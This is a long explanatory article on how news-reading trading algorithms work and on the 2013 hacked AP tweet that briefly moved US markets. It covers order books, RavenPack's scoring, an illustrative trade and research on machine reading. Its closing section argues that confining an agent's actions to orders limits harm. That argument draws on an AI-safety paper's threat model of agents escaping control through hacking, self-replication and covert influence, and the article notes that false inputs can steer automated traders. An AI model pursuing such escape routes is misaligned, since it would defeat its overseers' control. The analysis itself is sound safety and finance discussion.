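# News-reading trading algorithms and the 2013 hacked Associated Press tweet

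## The false tweet of 23 April 2013 and the minutes after it

A news-reading trading algorithm is a program that turns text or news data into orders to buy or sell, without a person deciding each trade. Such programs drew wide public attention on 23 April 2013, when hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. The episode later became known as the "Hack Crash" or "Hash Crash".

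The episode is of interest beyond finance because a trading program can act only by sending orders to an exchange, while its inputs can come from anywhere, including a war, a court ruling or a stolen password at a news agency. Some people think the limit on actions keeps such a program safe, while others think that inputs this wide undo much of the protection. The crash can also be explained by the wider market, where many other programs and people were reacting to the same falling prices.

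### Orders, market makers and agents

An order is an instruction to an exchange to buy, sell or cancel, with a quantity and usually a price. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016), a study of the tweet's effect on the Toronto Stock Exchange, distinguishes four kinds. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, the maximum quantity and how long the order stays in force. An immediate-or-cancel order is a limit order with no time in force, so any part that does not trade immediately lapses. A market order sets no price limit and trades at the best available price. A cancel order removes a limit order that the trader placed earlier. Many investors also use stop-loss orders, which automatically turn into sales once the price drops to a chosen level.

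Limit orders that have not yet traded wait in a list called the order book. Suppose the highest price any buyer offers for a share is $99.99 and the lowest price any seller asks is $100.01. The two-cent gap is the spread, and researchers use the midpoint, $100, as the price at that instant. If a market order to sell 500 shares arrives and the buyers at $99.99 want only 200, the other 300 go to the next buyers down the list, at $99.98 or less. So the price falls when sell orders use up the best offers to buy, and it can also fall when buyers cancel their orders. Liquidity is the ability to trade without moving the price much, and a book with many orders close to the midpoint provides it.

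Much of that liquidity comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and who earn the spread. Their business has a weak point, which is news. In a model that Baldauf and Mollner adapt from earlier work, a slow market maker breaks even when

λ_jump × Pr(|J| > s/2) × E(|J| − s/2, given |J| > s/2) = λ_invest × s/2

Here s is the spread, λ_invest is the rate at which ordinary investors arrive to trade, λ_jump is the rate at which news changes the value of the share, and J is the size of the change. The right-hand side is the market maker's income, because each investor in effect pays half the spread. The left-hand side is the market maker's loss to faster traders, who trade at its old price before it can cancel. In the example above, half the spread is one cent. If news cuts the share's value by 50 cents and someone sells to the market maker at the old price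 of $99.99, the market maker loses 49 cents a share, as much as 49 ordinary trades bring in. Market makers therefore widen the spread, or rush to cancel their quotes, when news is more frequent or changes the share's value more.

Which traders bear that loss depends on their speed. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade and cancel orders within milliseconds, and many are market makers. Baldauf and Mollner cite an estimate by the research firm TABB Group that high-frequency trading made up 49% of US trading volume in 2013.

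All these programs are agents in the computer science sense. An agent is anything that receives inputs and produces actions by some rule; formally, the rule is a function from the history of inputs so far to the next action. The definition requires no understanding or intention. A thermostat is an agent whose input is temperature and whose actions are switching the heating on or off. A market maker's program receives prices and other traders' orders, and it produces limit orders and cancellations. A news-reading algorithm also receives text. An engineer can restrict an agent's inputs and actions separately. A news-reading algorithm's possible actions can be described in a short list (buy, sell or cancel, which share, how many, at what price), but its possible inputs can't, because a sentence can be about anything.

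### From 13:07:50 to 13:13

By early afternoon on Tuesday 23 April, strong results from Netflix and DuPont had lifted the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, by about 1%, the Portland Press Herald reported. At 13:07:50 Eastern time, the AP's main Twitter account posted, "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured".

That timestamp comes from Baldauf and Mollner. Newspapers gave times from 1:05 to 1:08 p.m., which are too imprecise for working out how programs behaved. Baldauf and Mollner's figure is also slightly uncertain, because the Toronto exchange stamped its records only to the second and its clock may not have matched Twitter's exactly. They therefore begin their analysis ten seconds before the tweet to be sure of catching the first reaction.

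A close reader of the AP might have doubted the tweet. Emmett Kilduff, head of the Dublin analytics firm Eagle Intel, told Reuters in a story carried by Carrier Management that the capitalization was wrong and that the agency writes "President Obama" or "Obama", never "Barack Obama". But the tweet came from the AP's real account, which had Twitter's "verified" mark. Gautam Dhingra, a Chicago hedge fund manager, told Reuters that the same words from his own account would not have moved the market, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos*.

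Prices fell at once and kept falling for about two minutes. Whether programs or people sold first is disputed. Art Nolan, an interest-rate futures broker on the trading floor in Chicago, said a quiet day turned to ringing phones and shouting as customers who had seen the AP report called to check whether it was true. According to The Fiscal Times, more than 620,000 contracts of the most popular S&P 500 future were traded between 1:09 and 1:12 p.m., along with more than 180,000 futures on ten-year US government bonds. A future is a contract to buy or sell at a later date for a price agreed now, and traders often use index futures to bet on the whole market at once.

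The first definite denial came at 13:10:02, two minutes and twelve seconds after the tweet, when Sam Hananel, an AP writer, asked readers on Twitter to ignore the report because hackers had got into the account. Four seconds later Evan McMorris-Santoro, a correspondent in the White House basement, added that the account seemed hacked. Prices reached their low at about the same moment. The denials may have prompted the recovery, but The Fiscal Times describes traders who had already begun to question the report, and the price record alone cannot show which caused prices to turn.

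Dataminr, a New York firm that scans Twitter and sells alerts to investors, warned its clients at 1:11 p.m. that the account was probably hacked. Its evidence was the message from the White House basement. Carrier Management noted that the recovery had already started by then. The Associated Press (2013) issued its formal statement at 1:12 p.m., and by about 1:13 stocks, bonds and oil were trading roughly where they had been before the tweet. Jay Carney, the White House spokesman, told a news briefing that he had just been with the president, who was fine.

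### What prices did

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, dropped from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). That is 143 points, or just under 1%; other outlets rounded it to 145 or 150. The fall erased the day's gain and left the index about 13 points below Monday's close. The index then recovered to finish Tuesday up 152 points at 14,719, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare*, and the S&P 500 closed 1.04% higher.

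Baldauf and Mollner provide the most precise published trace of the fall, using a Toronto-listed fund (symbol XSP) that tracks the S&P 500. The fund's midpoint price fell from 18.085 to 17.915 Canadian dollars, or 0.95%, in just over two minutes, and recovered about as fast. Before the tweet, its spread was almost always one cent, the minimum. Afterwards it was sometimes wider, as the break-even equation predicts when market makers are suddenly unsure what a share is worth.

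Between 13:07:40 and 13:10:00, 489 of the 2,367 securities in the Toronto sample fell, 219 rose and 1,405 did not move; the remaining 254 lacked the quotes needed to classify them. Banks and financial companies tended to fall, and mining companies tended to rise. Gold also rose. This is the usual pattern of a flight to safety, and it suggests that traders (or their programs) were responding to what the message meant for different assets rather than selling whatever they held.

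Other markets followed the same pattern. Crude oil fell from $89 a barrel to $88.40, according to the Associated Press. *Markets briefly roiled on bogus AP blasts tweet*, a Reuters report by Moon (2013), put the drop at up to 70 cents within three minutes. The euro extended its losses against the dollar, and the dollar gave up some of its gains against the yen. Investors also rushed into US government bonds. A bond's yield, the return a new buyer would earn, falls when its price rises. Business Recorder reported that the yield on the ten-year Treasury note dropped to 1.643%, its lowest since the previous December. By mid-afternoon it was back at 1.701%. Sean Murphy, who traded Treasuries at Société Générale, thought the jump in bond prices had caught traders who were betting on higher yields and forced them to undo those bets quickly.

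### How much money disappeared

Press reports of the value lost range from $121 billion to $200 billion. Each outlet, or the data service behind it, estimated the loss by multiplying a percentage fall by the market value of some set of companies. The figures differ because they made different choices in that calculation.

The best-known figure for the lost market value, $136.5 billion, came from Reuters. The International Business Times printed the calculation behind it, a 0.93% fall in the S&P 500, whose companies were worth about $14.6 trillion. Each hundredth of a percentage point is worth nearly $1.5 billion, so the result depends heavily on which instants one picks as the start and the bottom. WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gives $121 billion for the same 500 companies, which corresponds to a fall of about 0.83%. The Portland Press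 Herald gives $134 billion and The Fiscal Times about $140 billion, both close enough to the Reuters figure for rounding and timing to explain the difference.

The $200 billion figure covers more companies than the S&P 500. *The Tweet That Rocked Wall Street* (2013) gives the Reuters estimate for the S&P 500 alongside a USA Today figure of nearly $200 billion for the broader market. In *My Kingdom for a Tweet…* (2013), the political scientist Joshua Tucker also applied $200 billion to the US stock market as a whole. A 1% fall produces that loss only if the shares are worth $20 trillion, so $200 billion is best read as a round number for the entire market. The percentage fall, about 1%, is the more reliable measure.

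These sums are changes in market value, not money that anyone took. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, including the great majority that nobody is trading. If a company has a million shares at $100 each and someone sells 100 of them at $99, its market value drops by $1 million, although only $9,900 changed hands. If the next trade is at $100, the $1 million comes back, and an owner who didn't trade in between has lost nothing.

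The seller at $99 has lost the $100 that waiting would have saved, and the buyer has gained it. Real losses on 23 April were of this kind. They fell on people who sold near the bottom and could not buy back as cheaply, including investors whose stop-loss orders went off during the slide, as Carrier Management reported. They also fell on the bond traders Murphy described, who had to buy at the top. Joe Fox, founder of the online brokerage Ditto Trade, guessed that the tweet had cost some people millions of dollars. Calculating the total would require the buyer, seller and price of every trade in several markets, and a record of what each party did afterwards. Index levels don't include that information. The total was a transfer between traders and has no fixed relation to the $136.5 billion.

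### The hack and the people charged with it

The attackers needed only one password and did not have to break into Twitter or any trading system. The fullest account is in the indictment in *United States of America v. Ahmad 'Umar Agha and Firas Dardar* (2018), before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Prosecutors allege that, on or about the day of the tweet, members of a group called the Syrian Electronic Army emailed AP employees from a genuine but compromised account at the United Nations refugee agency. At least one employee clicked on a link in the email and entered a login on a website the group controlled. The group used the login to get into the AP's Twitter account, changed the password and posted the message.

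This technique, a deceptive email tailored to particular people, is called spearphishing. Business Insider's *Inside The Clever Hack That Fooled The AP* cites Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, as saying that the email went to about ten people, looked like a UN news item, used the name of a real UN employee and linked to what seemed to be a Washington Post article. Talking Points Memo (2013) quoted Mike Baker, an AP reporter, as saying that he and some colleagues had received an "impressively disguised" email less than an hour before the hack. According to prosecutors, the group had used another UN refugee agency address eight days earlier to obtain the logins of more than 40 employees of National Public Radio, the US public broadcaster. Twitter suspended the AP's account, which stayed offline for about 20 hours, according to iMediaEthics (2013).

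The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility almost immediately. KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets* reported that at least two groups had taken credit, so the claim alone was weak evidence. The FBI opened an investigation the same day, according to The Hill's *FBI investigating fake tweet about White House explosions, Obama injury*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, looked into the price swing. One of its commissioners, Daniel Gallagher, said in an interview carried by the Daily Maverick that he could not yet tell exactly what the facts were.

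In March 2016, almost three years later, the U.S. Department of Justice announced criminal complaints against three Syrian men in *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*. It accused Ahmad Umar Agha, known online as "The Pro", and Firas Dardar, "The Shadow", of a conspiracy that included a hoax about a terrorist attack, and the FBI offered $100,000 for information leading to their arrest. The announcement mentioned the false tweet but identified the victim only as "a prominent media organization". The third man, Peter Romar, pleaded guilty that September, but his case concerned extortion of online businesses, not the AP hack, according to the department's *Syrian Man Affiliated with Syrian Electronic Army Pleads Guilty*.

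A grand jury indicted Agha and Dardar on eleven counts in May 2018, this time with the AP named among the targets. KSL's *2 Syrian nationals indicted in pro-Assad hacking scheme* attributes the timing to the five-year limit on prosecuting some of the alleged crimes, which was about to run out. Both men were still at large, probably in Syria. The investigation had produced two named suspects and a detailed, plausible account of the method, but no court had tested that account at trial.

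According to the indictment, the group aimed to spread propaganda for the Assad government and retaliate against its critics. The paragraph on the AP alleges a theft and a false message but doesn't mention any trade. The International Business Times' *AP Twitter Hack* quotes the group's website, which said the tweet had caused "some chaos" as well as a decline in some US stocks. Hackers who wanted to embarrass a news agency moved share prices across North America, apparently without trying to. Somebody who did want to move prices could have sold beforehand and bought back at the bottom. Hugh Thompson, who organised a large annual security conference, told KQED that criminals would notice the opportunity.

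### April 2013

Two bombs had exploded at the finish of the Boston Marathon on 15 April, eight days before the tweet. A manhunt and a lockdown of the city followed, and by the end of that week one suspect was dead and the police had captured the other. These events made a report of two explosions at the White House more believable than it would have been at another time. The Fiscal Times describes investors as already on edge. A well-informed person trading without a computer might reasonably have sold on the news, so the fall in prices does not by itself prove that any trading program was defective.

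On 2 April the SEC had also confirmed that companies could release important information through outlets such as Facebook and Twitter, so long as they told investors in advance where to look (Inside Tech Media, *SEC Approves Use of Social Media to Communicate with Investors*, 2013). The confirmation came in a report on Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, who had announced on his personal Facebook page in July 2012 that the company had streamed more than a billion hours of video in a month. Netflix had issued no press release and made no regulatory filing. Also in April 2013, Bloomberg added Twitter to its terminals, the data screens on which much of Wall Street works.

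Traders now had a stronger reason to monitor Twitter with software, since a company could announce its results there first. The SEC's approval covered only companies' own announcements on channels they had identified beforehand, and offered no assurance about news agencies' accounts. But a firm that connected its programs to Twitter for company news could easily receive the AP's posts through the same connection.

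## How a program turns a news item into an order

Before a news-reading algorithm can trade on a news item, it has to work out what the item is about, whether it is new, whether it is good or bad, and what trade, if any, to make. Many trading firms buy the first three answers from vendors as news analytics, which are machine-made scores for each item that also cover which company it concerns and how relevant it is. The trading firm then writes the part that decides on orders.

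RavenPack, a major vendor, details its scoring in a manual for university researchers, *User Guide and Service Overview for WRDS Users* (2016). The manual came out three years after the false tweet, but RavenPack was already selling relevance and tone scores in 2009.

### From text to scores

The vendor's software receives an item, records the time to the millisecond and notes the source. By 2016 RavenPack took in the Dow Jones newswires and newspapers, more than 19,000 websites, and over 100,000 press releases and regulatory disclosures a day. It ranked each source's trustworthiness from 1 for the most reliable to 10 for outright fabrication, and every item from a source had the same rank.

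Next the software looks for names. It has a database of almost 200,000 companies, places, organisations, currencies and commodities, with the abbreviations, stock symbols and subsidiaries that a journalist might use for each. It then compares the headline with thousands of templates to identify the event. A bankruptcy template might consist of a company name, a verb for filing, a word for bankruptcy and a place. RavenPack had more than 2,000 event categories and tagged each company's role in an event. The buyer and the target in a takeover get different tags, since the same news can raise one share price and lower the other.

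Each company or place in the story then gets a relevance score from 0 to 100. It scores 100 if it plays a main part in a recognised event and usually at least 90 if its name is in the headline. A bank that changes its rating of another company's shares scores 20.

A novelty score measures whether the story is a repeat. The first report of an event scores 100, and further reports within 24 hours score 75, 56, 42 and so on. The manual suggests that clients consider trading only on stories that score 100, because repeats may move prices less. This is sensible if the news is true, but it rules out corroboration, which means waiting for a second, independent source before acting. The program will trade on a false first report and ignore any later report that could have been used to check it.

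Tone is the hardest thing to score. *Sentiment Analytics Overview*, in *The Handbook of News Analytics in Finance*, describes two methods that RavenPack used. One maps words and phrases to preset values. The other trains a Bayes classifier on several thousand stories that financial experts have labelled positive, negative or neutral. The classifier then estimates from the words in a new story which label the experts would have chosen. RavenPack reported that its trained classifiers were between 80% and 96% accurate. It had a separate tone score for events, from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Experts had rated each kind of event in advance, and the software adjusted the rating for details such as the number of casualties or a word like "catastrophic".

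The manual includes a real example from 17 July 2014, when a headline reported that a Malaysian passenger plane had crashed in Ukraine. The software gave Ukraine a relevance of 100, a novelty of 100 and an event tone of 29. It classified the story as an aircraft accident, within its group for industrial accidents. A missile had shot the plane down, but the headline didn't mention one.

Sixteen minutes later, a similar headline from the Daily Express produced a record for the airline itself. The event tone was again 29, but a second tone score, which combines several classifiers, was exactly 50. The manual's sample trading rule for the combined score is to buy above 50, sell below 50 and otherwise hold. A program following that rule would not have traded the airline's shares, but it would have sold them if it had applied the rule to the event tone instead.

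RavenPack took about 250 milliseconds on average to deliver its scores after a story arrived. A long article could take 600 milliseconds.

### From scores to an order

The client's own program usually begins by discarding most items, for example everything with a relevance below 90. The simplest programs then apply a fixed rule like the one above. A more careful program forecasts the price from many variables, including the news score, recent price movements, trading volume and the prices of related assets. It trades only if the forecast change is larger than the cost of trading, which includes at least the spread.

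The program then chooses a quantity. A stronger forecast justifies a larger order, but the firm's risk limits and the number of shares on offer cap its size. The program also picks the type of order. A market order is almost certain to trade, while an immediate-or-cancel order guards against a bad price. Finally, the program sends the order to the exchange.

A program can react to news without buying or selling. RavenPack lists managing risk in market-making among the uses of its data, and a market maker that receives a very negative score can cancel its offers to buy.

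### Three designs from 2013

News-reading programs varied widely at the time of the false tweet. Some firms bought scored feeds of the kind RavenPack sold. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013), published two days after the crash, explained that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters both offered one. Their software tagged individual words, gave each a value and added the values up. Gandel supposed that a sentence containing "bombing", "White House", "Obama" and "injured" would score as strongly negative. In 2012, the Harvard professor Chris Malloy had estimated that nearly a third of high-frequency trading firms were considering whether to add inputs such as news articles to their programs.

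A firm could also use a keyword rule instead of scores, sending a set order whenever a listed source publishes certain words. This works well for scheduled announcements. Gandel reported that most programs responded only to specific events such as the monthly US jobs figures. The programmer knows in advance who will publish those figures, when, and in what form, so the program only has to compare them with what the market expected. Reports of explosions, by contrast, come at no fixed time and in no fixed wording.

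The riskiest design connected Twitter directly to the part of the program that places orders. StreamBase, which supplied technology to high-speed trading firms, had let its clients include tweets in their trading programs since 2009. With a raw feed, no editor or vendor checks an anonymous account's tweet before it can trigger an order. A program that counts mentions may also treat a thousand retweets of one message as a thousand reports. Less than a year before the crash, Jamais Cascio, a fellow at the Institute for the Future, a think tank, predicted in a blog post that hackers would put a false story on a major media website, that Twitter bots would spread it, and that the market would fall. How many firms had connected Twitter directly to their order systems by 2013 is disputed.

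### One headline, two programs

Suppose a news agency's account posts "Explosion at Corvane refinery in Texas, 12 injured", about an invented company called Corvane. The highest offer to buy Corvane's shares is $39.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $40.01. The table shows how one program using a scored feed and another using a keyword rule would process the headline, each running alone. The scored feed's scales and timing follow RavenPack's manual, and the other numbers are made up.

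| Step | Scored feed | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Rank 1 | On the list of trusted accounts |
| Company | Corvane, relevance 100 | "Corvane" is on the watch list |
| Event | Industrial accident | "Explosion" is on the list of bad words |
| Novelty | 100, the first report | No check |
| Tone | 27 | No score |
| Price forecast | Down 0.20% | None |
| Order | Sell 2,000 shares at $39.95 or better, immediate-or-cancel | Sell 5,000 shares at any price |
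| Time taken | About 250 milliseconds | A few milliseconds |

Based on past data, the program predicts a price fall of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) for each point of tone below 50, so a tone of 27 gives a fall of 23 basis points. It adds back 3 because the share has been rising this morning, which leaves a predicted fall of 20 basis points, or 8 cents. If the forecast is right, the midpoint will drop to $39.92 and the program can buy the shares back at $39.93. Any sale above that price would make a profit, but the program sets its limit at $39.95 to leave room for error. It sells 100 shares for each basis point of the predicted fall, so the order is for 2,000 shares.

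Buyers offering $39.95 or more want only 1,500 shares in total. The program sells those at an average of $39.97, and its order for the remaining 500 lapses. The keyword rule's market order goes much further down the order book and sells all 5,000 shares at an average of $39.90.

If the report is true and the forecast is right, the scored program makes 4 cents a share, or $60. The keyword rule loses 3 cents a share, or $150, because its own order pushed the price below the level the news justified. If the report is false and the old prices return, both programs buy back at $40.01, so the scored program loses $60 and the keyword rule loses $550.

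The scored program would have done nothing if the source had ranked too low, if the software had not recognised Corvane, if the relevance had been below 90, if another agency had already reported the explosion, if the tone had been close to 50, or if the forecast fall had been smaller than the spread. But a well-written false report from a trusted account passes all these tests, because they check whether a message is relevant and worth trading on, not whether it is true. Only the price limit and the modest size of the order offered any protection, by reducing the loss from a mistaken trade.

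The keyword rule would have sold unless the account or the words were missing from its lists, so it would also have sold on "Corvane denies reports of explosion".

Unlike this example, the Associated Press tweet named no company. RavenPack gives no relevance score to a company that a story doesn't mention, so a program that traded only on company scores would have had nothing to sell. To trade on the tweet, a firm needed a link from "White House" or "Obama" to something like an S&P 500 future. A keyword list could provide one, and so could the separate RavenPack feed that scores places, governments and currencies. Even then, a client who bought only the Dow Jones edition would not have received the report unless a Dow Jones journalist had repeated it.

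### What programs read in 2026

Trading systems now routinely read presidential posts. When Donald Trump posts on Truth Social, the social network he part-owns, they take in the text within seconds and decide what to buy or sell a few seconds later, according to *The market moves before Trump posts*, an article in The Conversation by political communication researchers. The article counts 1,341 posts from his account between 25 January and 8 April 2026, of which 173 concerned oil.

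Such posts are hard to score. On 4 March Trump wrote that Venezuela's president was doing a great job and that oil was beginning to flow. More oil should lower the price, but a fund that tracks the oil price jumped about five minutes after the post. The Conversation attributes this to traders struggling to interpret an unpredictable president. Five minutes is also far too long for a machine's first response. Price movements around a post are not always reactions to it. In several of the 15 cases of unusual trading that The Conversation reports, including the most striking, the price had moved sharply in the minutes before Trump posted.

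Straight Arrow News' *The market largely ignores Trump's posts. These are the exceptions* reports a JPMorgan analysis which found that most of Trump's posts no longer move bond markets, although a few have a large effect. A program that reads his account therefore needs a good relevance filter more than a measure of tone.

Getting news faster is still worth money. In July 2026 Trump's media company announced Truth API, a paid feed that would deliver posts from top accounts milliseconds sooner. "Markets already move on Truth Social posts," its interim chief executive, Kevin McGurn, said in the announcement, also covered in CBS News' *Trump Media to sell faster access to top Truth Social accounts* (2026). *‘Milliseconds matter in modern markets’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Tyler Gellasch, a former Securities and Exchange Commission lawyer, who objected that the product would create a two-tiered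 market. Chester Spatt, once the commission's chief economist, pointed out that the Bloomberg terminal already sells faster access to information, and was more troubled that the president's company would collect the profits. By 11 August more than ten customers had signed up, at prices of up to $100,000 (Sunil, 2026, *Trump Media says Wall Street are paying up to $100K*).

These customers receive a post sooner, but they have no more evidence that the account's owner wrote it than the Associated Press's Twitter followers had in 2013.

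Programs' reading methods have changed more than their news sources. *A Grokwork Orange*, a column from the New Zealand think tank NZ Initiative, reports that financial firms have trained AI to read Trump's posts quickly. A language model can replace both the templates and the word lists. The firm gives it the post and asks which assets the post affects, in which direction and how strongly, and ordinary code turns the answer into an order or discards it. A template works only on sentence forms that somebody anticipated, while a language model can also handle sarcasm or a threat in new words. The possible actions are the same as in 2013. Researchers have since tested how traders that use language models respond to fabricated news.

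### Separating the effect of machine reading from the effect of the news

It is difficult to show that news-reading programs move prices, because a share that falls after a bad headline might have fallen just as far if only people had read it. An ideal experiment would withhold the machine-made scores for a random selection of articles and see what changed. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to "Read" the News*, used RavenPack's mistakes as a substitute for that experiment.

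RavenPack launched its fast service in April 2009 and released improved versions in 2011 and September 2012. It also ran each version over old articles, back to February 2004. For any article, the researchers could therefore see the relevance score that traders had received at the time and the score that the better software gave later. They treated the later score as correct, counted 90 or more as relevant, and sorted the articles into groups:

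- Correctly flagged articles were relevant, and the old software marked them as relevant.
- Missed articles were relevant, but the old software gave them a low score or failed to link them to the company.
- False alarms were of little relevance, but the old software marked them as relevant.

Missed articles are close to an ideal experiment because people could read them as usual, while programs that relied on RavenPack received no signal to act on. The main sample covers US common shares during trading hours from April 2009 to September 2012. It has 321,912 article-company pairs, of which 7,342 were missed. Von Beschwitz and colleagues measured each share's price every second as the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, and left out any article that followed another about the same company within 15 minutes.

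They assumed that only programs could react within five seconds, while two minutes was long enough for a person to read an article and trade. For each article they calculated

speed of price response = |R₁| / (|R₁| + |R₂|)

where R₁ is the percentage price change from one second before the article to five seconds after it, and R₂ is the change from then until two minutes after. If a share moves 2 basis points in the first interval and 8 in the second, the speed is 20%.

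The table shows the difference between correctly flagged and missed articles, after controlling for the company, the date, the type of news and wider market movements. The column for the years before the launch is a check, because traders didn't yet have the scores. A difference there would mean that the two groups of articles themselves differed.

| Measure, over the first five seconds | After the launch | Before the launch |
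|---|---|---|
| Speed of price response | +1.3 percentage points | −0.01 |
| Share of two-minute trading volume | +0.5 percentage points | +0.02 |
| Price change in the direction of the tone score | +0.45 basis points | +0.11 |
| Index of the spread that traders paid | +0.013 | +0.004 |
| Index of price change per dollar traded | +0.014 | +0.006 |

All the differences after the launch are statistically significant, and none before it are. The average speed of response was 13.2%, so 1.3 points is an increase of about a tenth. Early trading volume rose by a similar proportion. Prices also moved in the direction of RavenPack's tone score, which suggests that programs were buying on good scores and selling on bad ones. The effect was stronger in industries where the scores had predicted prices well over the previous six months. Evidently the programs or their owners were tracking how reliable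 the scores were.

This is good evidence that machine reading had an effect of its own. The two groups were alike in company size, tone and the price movement over the whole day. When the researchers estimated the gap year by year, it stayed near zero until 2008 and then rose. But they did not observe who was trading, and inferred from the speed alone that programs were involved.

The last two rows of the table show a loss of liquidity. Both indices compare the first five seconds after an article with a period a few minutes earlier, and 0.5 means no change. If the spread would otherwise have stayed the same, an extra 0.013 means it widened by about 5%. In *First to ‘read’ the news*, a summary for general readers, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) attribute the loss to market makers, who pull back after relevant news because only some traders have the scores. The break-even equation for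 market makers would suggest the same explanation.

In January 2010 Internet Capital Group announced that it had bought back 400,000 of its own shares, which is normally good news for the price. The old software did not recognise the company, and the share price didn't respond for about 30 seconds. When Genzyme, a biotechnology company, announced a $2 billion buyback that May, the software flagged it correctly, and much of the price movement came within five seconds.

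False alarms resemble the Associated Press tweet because programs acted on a bad signal. On 23 May 2012 SPS Commerce, a software company, announced that NetSuite had named it partner of the year. The old software gave the story a relevance score of 96 for NetSuite, and the improved version gave it 20. NetSuite's shares moved at once, and part of the move reversed after 30 seconds.

On average, prices reacted to false alarms in the first few seconds much as they did to relevant news. The reaction began to reverse after about 30 seconds, and most of it had disappeared within two minutes. Von Beschwitz and colleagues attribute the correction to people who had by then read the article.

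The statistics behind this part of the study are weaker. The researchers could not compare false alarms with ordinary irrelevant articles, because false alarms already moved prices more before the launch. They instead compared false alarms before and after the launch, so other changes in the market, such as the growth of high-frequency trading, could have affected the result. By this comparison, the launch added a statistically significant 0.56 basis points to the price movement in the first five seconds. From then until two minutes after the article, prices moved 0.66 basis points less in the direction of the tone than they had before the launch. That is about enough to cancel the early movement, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that there was no reversal. The researchers attribute the imprecision to the small sample of 20,588 articles, which is plausible. The initial push is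 well established, but the evidence for the 30-second correction is mostly the graph of average prices.

Later versions of the paper are more modest. The 2015 version likened the distortions to miniature flash crashes (sudden falls that quickly reverse). In a Federal Reserve edition, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018) call them small and quickly corrected, and add that news analytics has the greatest effect for press releases. In the journal version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) claim "an effect" where earlier versions had claimed a causal one. The study measures only one vendor's influence, though, so programs that used other feeds or their own software would add to the total.

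### From single companies to the whole market

The results apply to ordinary news about single companies, and the effects are tiny. An extra 0.56 basis points on a $100 share is about half a cent. The Toronto fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 95 basis points after the false tweet, roughly 170 times as much. The study's results can't be scaled up to estimate the tweet's effect, because a false alarm about NetSuite concerns one company's shares, while a report of explosions at the White House gives traders a reason to sell almost everything at once. The study can't measure a market-wide shock because it ties every article to a company and adjusts for overall market movements.

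The errors also differed in type. The press release about SPS Commerce was true, and the software's only mistake was treating it as relevant to NetSuite. Anyone who read the release could see the mistake, so people began correcting the price within half a minute. The Associated Press tweet was relevant, new and negative in tone. Little in the message showed that it was false, so traders needed information from elsewhere, and the first definite denial took more than two minutes to arrive.

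## The case that a program limited to orders is safe

On one view of the 2013 crash, a news-reading algorithm is safe because it can only send orders. The program may misread the news and its owner may lose money, but the mistake can do no more harm than an order can. This safeguard is generally called action confinement, which means that an engineer limits the kinds of output an agent can produce, whatever its inputs. The argument for it comes mainly from writings on AI safety, which contain little about trading.

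### What an order cannot do

No field in an order accepts a sentence, so a program that can only fill in orders cannot persuade anyone in words. It can't repeat a false report to the public or talk an employee into bending a rule. It can't copy itself, because an exchange doesn't run code that arrives in an order. It can't gain new access either. The hackers got into the Associated Press's account by emailing its staff, and the program can't send email. Every order belongs to an account, so the program can't trade with anyone else's money.

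*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on how people might lose control of advanced AI, argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the extent of its possible actions. Removing any one, it argues, would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Its extreme example of limited affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. The dangers it describes include hacking infrastructure, paying people to carry out tasks, secretly influencing leaders and self-replication. A program that can only send orders can do none of these, however intelligent it is.

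The paper also warns that restricting a system to the internet is a much weaker limit than it sounds. Human hackers do great damage online, and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. Restricting a program to orders is a far tighter limit. Suppose a program can buy or sell any of 500 different shares, in one of ten quantities, at a price set by a fixed rule. It has 10,000 possible orders, and an engineer could check every one. A 140-character tweet that uses only lower-case letters and spaces has 27^140 possible versions, or about 10^200, and nobody could work out in advance how readers would respond to each.

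The limit has to hold even if the program's news-reading part goes wrong. If that part runs on a computer with an open internet connection, it may be able to do more than its designer intended. A firm can prevent this with separate software that passes on valid orders for one account and blocks everything else.

### Capping the loss in advance

Suppose a firm gives a program $1 million and a position limit of $200,000, which is the most it may have invested in shares at any time. The program may not borrow money or sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). The firm can then work out the worst outcomes before the program trades.

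| What happens | Loss |
|---|---|
| The program sells $200,000 of an index fund at the bottom of a 0.95% fall and buys it back after a full recovery | $1,900 |
| It holds $200,000 of shares that halve in price overnight | $100,000 |
| It holds $200,000 of shares that become worthless | $200,000 |
| It keeps making bad trades until the money runs out | $1,000,000 |

The 0.95% in the top row is how far the Toronto index fund fell after the false tweet. Even with the worst possible timing, the program would have lost less than 0.2% of its capital.

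The position limit caps the loss from any one holding, but it doesn't stop small losses from adding up. If the program buys 4,000 shares at $40.01 and sells them at $39.99, it loses $80. A faulty program that did this once a second would lose more than $800,000 in three hours without breaking the position limit. A daily loss limit of $20,000 would stop it after 250 of these trades, or just over four minutes.

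The ban on short selling is essential to the example. While the most the program can lose on shares it owns is their full value, its loss on a short sale has no limit because the share price can keep rising. If the program sold $200,000 of shares short and the price tripled, it would lose $400,000. A firm that wants to profit from bad news about shares it doesn't own therefore needs another way to cap its losses, such as an option to buy the shares at a fixed price.

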